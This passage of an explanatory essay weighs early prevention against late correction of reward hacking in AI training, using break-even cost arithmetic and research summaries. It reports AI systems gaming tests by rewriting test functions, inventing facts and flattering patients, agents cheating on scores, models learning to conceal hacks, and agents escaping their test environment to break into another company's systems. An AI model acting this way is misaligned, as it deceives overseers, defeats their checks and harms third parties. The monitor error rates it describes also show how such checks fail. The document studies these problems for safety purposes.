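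After the correction, only about ten answers in 2,400 (0.41 percent) were still misaligned. With the same formatting instruction, a model trained on a mixture with 90 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 25 percent of the time. Even the lower rate could matter in a system that handles millions of requests, but this experiment gives little reason to think late correction is useless.

The good examples also seem to have worked better when they came later. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed them in from the start, so that insecure code made up only 20 percent of the data, the formatting instruction still led the model to give misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time. They didn't set out to compare the two orders, and the amounts of data may have differed. But the result suggests that diluting bad examples is a poor substitute for removing them.

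Dubiński and colleagues also measured how much misbehaviour inoculation leaves hidden. In one experiment, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 permission to answer trivia questions wrongly and trained it on wrong answers. When they later repeated the permission, the model misbehaved in 21.6 percent of its answers to unrelated questions if it had trained on another model's responses, and in 11.6 percent if it had trained on its own. In another experiment, training DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers that included written reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. Anthropic's models also learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked better for them.

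A model's internal activity could help reveal problems that tests miss. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified a pattern of internal activity associated with "toxic" characters in text. The pattern was more active in a model trained to reward hack, even though that model scored 0 percent on the main misalignment test. A developer could check whether a correction also reduces this activity. The activity doesn't prove that a model will misbehave, so a developer who finds it would still need to run further tests.

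A score used to choose between repairs is itself a proxy that someone can game. When Chen and colleagues' agents tried to improve the score on only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten of the 39, they used training data that copied the format of a test. Developers can guard against this by hiding some tests from whoever designs the repair, as Chen and colleagues did. Those tests should include situations like the ones in which the model first learned the habit.

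When a model is tested matters too. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that began to hack, went back to solving problems honestly and later returned to hacking. The researchers suspected that hacking returned when honest solutions earned too little reward. To test this, they limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each training step. The lower the limit, the sooner the hacking came back. A developer who tested such a model during its honest period could conclude that the problem was gone, although harder tasks would bring it back.

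Some corrections can strengthen the behaviour they are meant to reduce. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models on bad data and then trained them on labels produced by methods that favour consistent answers. Two of these methods reduced reward hacking in 80 percent of runs. But across all the methods, only 12 to 42 percent of runs reduced sycophancy, so the training made it worse more often than better. This kind of failure comes from using the wrong method, which might have failed just as badly if applied earlier.

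### Blocking the habit during or after training

Researchers have also applied the same kind of intervention during and after the training that causes misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) blocked a pattern of internal activity linked to misalignment while a model trained on bad data. After two passes through the data, the model gave misaligned answers 0.024 percent of the time, compared with 25.3 percent without the block. The block worked less well when it was applied to an already misaligned model as it generated answers.

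The experiment leaves two explanations open for this result. The misbehaviour may no longer have depended only on the blocked pattern, in which case the delay did make it harder to correct. Or the block used afterwards may have been weaker than the one used during training.

Early blocking doesn't always last either. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a similar method prevented emergent misalignment during one pass through the training data, but the misbehaviour appeared when training continued. Prevention can therefore require ongoing work, which a fair comparison with late correction would have to include.

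### Continuing from a damaged model or starting again

Developers may sometimes do better to abandon a damaged model than to repair it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examined training in several rounds. In each round, researchers updated the reward model, which scores answers, with new human feedback and then trained the language model to score well on it. Starting each round from the original language model was reliable. Models started from other points often failed to recover if early training had exploited weaknesses in the reward model, even though later reward models were more accurate.

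This study is closer to reward hacking than the experiments on emergent misalignment are, and it suggests that a better grader alone may not undo what a model has already learned. However, it compares different starting points rather than different delays before correction. If a model fails to recover, the later rounds may have been a poor correction, so the failure doesn't necessarily show that the same correction would have been easier a round earlier.

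Only Xu's experiment shows the same correction achieving less the longer it is delayed, and it doesn't measure how much effort a full repair takes. Huang and colleagues found equally quick repairs after every delay, followed by faster relapses. The other results mainly show that some methods are incomplete, or that some repairs take little effort at the one point where researchers tried them. Premise 2's claim that reward hacking becomes harder to remove is therefore plausible but largely untested.

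Even if reward hacking does take more training to remove when it is found later, a team can limit the extra training by starting again from a point before the tendency appeared. In the earlier example of a 600-step run where the tendency appears at step 100, a team would have no reason to spend 700 steps correcting the final model, because it could repair the grader and repeat the last 500 steps. It would have to repeat more training if the tendency came from fine-tuning or pretraining.

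## What early prevention costs and when waiting is better

Premise 3, that early prevention costs less than the late cost it avoids, is less likely to hold if a team can limit the late cost by going back to a clean checkpoint.

### The break-even rule

On average, an early measure pays for itself if

*A* + *F* < *p* × *d* × (*L* − *E*)

Here *A* is the cost of the measure and *F* is the cost of its false alarms. *p* is the chance that the problem occurs, and *d* is the share of cases the measure catches. *L* is the cost of a late repair, including any harm done before it, and *E* is the cost of an early repair.

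Suppose a design review costs 100 units and its false alarms cost another 20. The defect it is meant to catch occurs in 30 percent of projects, and the review catches half of those cases. If an early repair costs 10 units and a late one costs 1,000, the review saves an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × 990 = 148.5 units, more than the 120 it costs. If the repairs cost 1 and 100 units instead, the review saves only 14.85 units on average, so the team loses about 105 units by holding it.

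Late repair is 100 times as expensive as early repair in both cases, so a team can't use the cost-to-fix ratio to decide whether to act early, even if the ratio is accurate. It needs to know the difference between the two costs, how often the problem occurs and how often the measure would catch it.

Deming's rule for testing circuit boards covers the simplest case, where the test catches every fault and raises no false alarms, and early repair is free. Few real checks are that accurate. In the example with the 1,000-unit repair, the review costs more than it saves if it catches less than about 40 percent of the problems. The team may not know the true share, because measuring it would require finding the problems the review missed.

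### When waiting is cheaper

Some defects, such as the integration mistakes that Derek Jones mentions, are cheaper to find by running the product. An early check for these has a high *A* or a low *d*. Jones also writes in *increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* that the available staff may limit how much checking a team can do in each phase. The TRW team learned from prototypes that users could accept a 4-second response, which a more careful reading of the specification probably wouldn't have shown.

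Michael Bolton, a software testing consultant, collects other cases on his site DevelopSense to challenge the slogan that a late fix is always more expensive. In one, a developer put off fixing a bug for months because the repair would have taken too much work. When he looked into it, he found that a library another company had released a week earlier made the repair trivial. In another, a programmer struggled with a problem for weeks and then set it aside. A colleague who had finished his own product fixed it within an hour.

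Bolton also describes bugs that never needed fixing, such as a minor fault that no customer complained about, or faults in a feature that the team later removed. Early specifications often change, and correcting a requirement is wasted work if the customer then drops it. Suppose customers drop 40 percent of the requirements in the 1,000-unit example. The early repair still costs 10 units each time, but the late repair is needed only 60 percent of the time, so its average cost falls to 600 units. The review now saves 0.3 × 0.5 × 590 = 88.5 units, less than the 120 it costs.

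Fixing a problem before release can also delay the release. Bolton imagines a company that misses its shipping date to fix a bug, reports no revenue for the quarter and goes out of business. The lost revenue is part of *A*, although it wouldn't appear in any record of repair times.

These cases show that later fixes aren't always more expensive, but they don't show that waiting is usually better. Bolton thinks later fixes are probably often, or even usually, more expensive. Several of his delays also turned out well by luck. The developer who put off fixing a bug didn't know that a library was coming, so his decision was good only if such help was reasonably likely. As with Beck's advice to decide late, waiting has value when a team can expect to learn something useful in the meantime.

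### Rare and severe harm

Bolton's own counterexample is the flaw in Intel's Pentium processor, where a few entries missing from a table made some calculations wrong. He puts the cost of dealing with the public reaction at about a billion dollars and thinks more careful work could probably have caught the mistake. A reader who replied to him cites dBase IV, a database program that Ashton-Tate released with a known defect that could corrupt records. The company had a repair ready soon after the release, so nearly all of the late cost came from harm rather than from the repair. According to the reader, this and other serious defects had already driven away so many customers that the company never recovered.

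A rare disaster can dominate the calculation in the same way. In the cheaper example, an early repair costs 1 unit and a late one 100, and the review isn't worth holding. If one late case in 100 instead does a million units of damage, the average late cost rises to 10,099 units and the review saves about 1,515, over twelve times its cost. A manager who looked only at typical projects would wrongly cancel the review.

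The weakness of this argument is that it depends on a probability nobody can measure well. The review breaks even if about one late case in 1,400 is a disaster. It is worth holding if the rate is one in 1,000 but not if it is one in 10,000, and a company with a few dozen past projects can't tell which rate it faces. Also, if the review finds half of the ordinary mistakes but none of the catastrophic ones, the million units can't be counted as a benefit.

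Average cost is the wrong measure for harm that no later payment could undo, or that would ruin the company before its losses averaged out. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi makes this distinction about accidents during AI training. He would accept some expected damage to other businesses if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did. He thinks the situation could be very different if the damage has no limit, for example if an accident might wreck the internet. A developer that leaves other people's losses out of *L* will also spend too little on prevention.

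Severe harm doesn't justify every precaution, because some are too expensive. Bolton points out that Intel still doesn't fix every fault it finds in testing, and that nobody would pay for the effort needed to make processors perfect.

### Predicting reward hacking before training

In model training, one unknown in the rule is *p*, the chance that a run will produce reward hacking. SimHack, the growth model that Deng and colleagues fitted to real training runs, can help estimate *p* because it predicts, before a run starts, the first step at which at least half of the trained model's attempts will be hacks.

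SimHack is first fitted to a few completed runs. It then simulates a new model's planned reinforcement learning run many times, using the model's rates of correct solutions and hacks before that run.

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion weights and used it to predict when hacking would take over under eight training plans for a model with 4 billion. The predicted median step was off by 11.3 percent on average. When they instead predicted five real runs from five other real runs of the same plan, the error was 23.5 percent. SimHack also ranked the plans by risk more accurately. Both methods had zero error on one plan, probably because hacking never took over before the run ended. Without that plan, SimHack's average error is about 13 percent.

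They also used the simulator to choose the order in which a model sees its training problems. With the four orders they chose, hacking became dominant 96.6 percent later than with four standard ones, and the model solved slightly more problems honestly before that point. However, some of the standard orders might be expected to do badly, such as one that started with the problems the model already hacked most often. They had also designed the chosen orders by hand before comparing them in the simulator, so part of the improvement came from the design.

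The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour), while a single run of the larger model took about 49. On these figures, SimHack uses less compute than trying out each plan if a developer has at least three to compare. But the 133 hours don't include measuring the larger model's starting rates. For that, Deng and colleagues collected 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, about a million in total, roughly 17 times as many as in an average training run in their data. They don't report how many GPU-hours this took. A developer has to do it only once per model and might manage with fewer answers, but it could still take more GPU-hours than the ten small runs.

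A prediction can also show that prevention isn't needed. If a developer plans to train for 200 steps and hacking is unlikely to take over before step 400, the developer may be able to leave some loopholes open and watch the run. SimHack's threshold is 50 percent, so the developer would still have to decide whether a lower rate of hacking is acceptable. SimHack also works only for hacks that the developer can already detect, on problems from the same collection as the earlier runs. Deng and colleagues tested it on two small models and two kinds of loophole, so its accuracy for a leading company's training is unknown.

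### Monitors during reinforcement learning

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, measured several of the costs in the break-even rule. They trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks with loopholes. In a coding task, the model could replace the function that ran the tests. In a medical chat, it could earn half the usual reward by agreeing with the patient's mistaken diagnosis. When writing biographies, it could score well by inventing facts, because the score gave double weight to detail. They repeated each experiment ten times with the training data in different orders.

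The training procedure used two kinds of monitor. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and a judge is a larger language model that reads the model's answers. When a monitor flagged an answer, the procedure either subtracted a penalty from the answer's score or left the answer out.

The probe for the coding task made many mistakes, even before training began. Its developers could make it stricter or more lenient about what to flag, but it caught more hacks only by flagging more honest answers:

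| Probe setting | Hacks flagged | Other answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flags little | 13 percent | 0.8 percent |
| Standard | 51 percent | 9.6 percent |
| Flags a lot | 88 percent | 39.7 percent |

False alarms are a particular problem while hacking is rare. If 100 answers out of 10,000 are hacks, the standard probe flags 51 of them along with about 950 other answers. A person who checked every flagged answer would find about one hack in every 20.

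These error rates help explain why simple penalties failed. A coding answer earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed the tests, so a successful hack earned 3.5. Honest attempts succeeded about 35 percent of the time when hacking took off, so they earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 on average. Hacking therefore had an advantage of 1.95 points, and it stops paying only if

penalty × (share of hacks flagged − share of honest attempts flagged) > 1.95

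With a penalty of 3 points, the two shares must differ by at least 65 percentage points. In the table they differ by 12, 41 and 48, so hacking still earned more than honest attempts at every setting. Wong and colleagues similarly calculate that with an imaginary monitor that is right 90 percent of the time, a hack would earn 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25.

In most of the runs with a simple penalty, the model still learned to hack. It also ended up worse at coding than a model trained without the loophole, and in the runs that used the probe, it was slightly worse than before training. Heavier penalties suppressed hacking better, as the calculation would suggest, but when the penalty was doubled and made proportional to the probe's score, 40 percent of the runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. Penalising visible signs of hacking can also teach a model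 to conceal it.

Using easier problems was a less demanding form of prevention. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in 60 percent of runs when it could already solve about half of the problems, and in all runs on the standard set, where it could initially solve 20 percent. Raising the success rate of honest attempts reduces the advantage of hacking. If 60 percent of honest attempts succeed, the advantage falls to 1.2 points, and a difference of 40 percentage points is enough to offset it. The standard probe just reaches that difference. This result doesn't conflict with SimHack's finding about training that goes from easy to hard, because Wong and colleagues replaced hard problems instead of leaving them for the end.

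They then combined easier problems with monitors that flagged more answers. They either used a more capable judge or left out the answers that the probe flagged. In the medical chat, the improved judge reduced hacking by 23.2 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with no measured loss of ability. The improved probe did almost as well. In the biography task, the judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points, but the probe reduced it by only 9.

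Stopping the hacking didn't always get the model to learn what it would have learned from a good score. With the improved judge, 32 percent of the facts in the model's biographies were correct, up from 23 percent before training. A model trained with equal weight on detail and correctness reached 49 percent. In this case, fixing the score worked better than monitoring a bad one. Similarly, Khalifa and colleagues got their best result by removing the cheating examples from the fine-tuning data. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully removed hacking without reducing performance somewhat, though the judge in the medical chat came close.

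The study used one small model, and its monitors acted while hacking was still developing. It therefore gives useful estimates of false alarms and the share of hacks caught, but it can't be used to estimate the difference between late and early repair costs.

### Safety cases between stages

Developers can also stop between stages and check whether it is safe to go on. In the earlier pipeline of 125 units, finding a fine-tuning fault before reinforcement learning saves 20 units of computing. If one run in ten has such a fault and the check catches half of them, the check saves an average of 1 unit per run, less than 1 percent of the pipeline's computing. If reinforcement learning takes 100 units instead of 20, the average saving is 5 units. An expensive review is hard to justify by the computing it saves, so developers have to justify it by the harm it prevents.

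The kind of check also matters. In Countdown-Code, testing the models' behaviour between the stages would have caught little, but inspecting the fine-tuning examples could have caught the problem.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes a demanding version of such a check. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's proposal moves the argument from deployment to training, though the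 company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

Some of the proposed checks address reward hacking directly. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would use AI agents and manual review to clean up training data, adjust graders to penalise models that exploit the test environment, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they wouldn't require anyone to check the fine-tuning data at the stage when bad examples first enter.

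As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the proposal would also have someone from another team write a dissent looking for flaws in the safety case, which the training team would have to answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, could each veto a run. If new evidence, such as a security hole, undermined the safety case, the company would have to be ready to pause every run that relied on it. 卜 expects training to take longer and compliance to cost more.

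OpenAI confirmed part of this in November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. OpenAI accepts that these requirements slow its releases, but it gives no figures for the delay or for the problems the reviews have caught, so outsiders can't apply the break-even rule to them. thezvi called the September proposal a good list to aim for but doubted that it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it. That would give developers more early warnings but also require more investigations.

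How often a developer should check a run depends heavily on what each check costs. Suppose a run has *T* steps, each check costs as much computing as *c* steps, and there is a chance *p* that hacking begins at some random point. If the developer checks every *n* steps, the checks cost *c* × *T* ÷ *n* in total, and a run that goes wrong wastes *n* ÷ 2 steps on average before the next check finds the problem. The total is lowest when

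*n* = √(2 × *c* × *T* ÷ *p*)

For a 600-step run with a 30 percent chance of hacking, an automatic test that uses as much computing as one step is worth running about every 63 steps, while a review that uses as much as 50 steps is worth running about every 447, or roughly once in the run. These figures assume that checks never miss hacking, and they count only computing. Counting harm as well would favor more frequent checks.

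### Cheap detection and costly restriction

Early intervention can mean watching for a problem or restricting what the model may do before a problem appears. OpenAI did both after some of its agents escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing used to run the monitored models. The restrictions were more disruptive, because OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, kept its largest planned run on hold and rebuilt its research systems, with "significant costs and delays".

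Monitoring can still save a lot of time. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test in which OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitors. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, on a system it had expanded after the incident, so the result may overstate how well the monitors would do against something unfamiliar. The alert in September, when a model in training reached the internet, is better evidence because nobody had staged it. A staff member began reviewing that alert within three minutes.

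Detection costs stay low only if staff can quickly dismiss false alarms. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects its teams to pause the affected activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In the example with the 1,000-unit repair, suppose the 20 units spent on false alarms came from checking 20 alarms at 1 unit each. If two of those alarms also led to pauses costing 50 units each, the measure's total cost would rise from 120 to 220 units, well above the 148.5 it saves. Better tools for investigating alarms can therefore matter as much as better monitors.

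How much a company loses by restricting its own models depends partly on what its competitors do. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, now propose common standards under which companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes a set level of capability. Such a rule could reduce the disadvantage of caution for each company because it would also slow down rivals. OpenAI has an obvious interest in seeing its rivals face the same restrictions, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the standards.

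A developer can often monitor every run and restrict only those that raise an alarm. Suppose restricting a run costs 100 units and prevents the problem entirely. Monitoring costs 5 units per run and raises an alarm in a fifth of runs, which the developer restricts in time. Monitoring and restricting together cost 25 units per run on average, 75 less than restricting every run. But if one run in ten has a problem and the monitor misses a fifth of these problems, 2 percent of runs go wrong. Restricting every run is then better only if a missed problem costs more than 3,750 units.

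When a coding model occasionally rewrites a test, missing the problem may cost far less than that, and monitoring is the better choice. An agent that escapes onto the internet and breaks into other companies' systems could easily cost more. That is a reason for restrictions that apply even to runs that have shown no signs of trouble, such as OpenAI's ban on live internet access during training.
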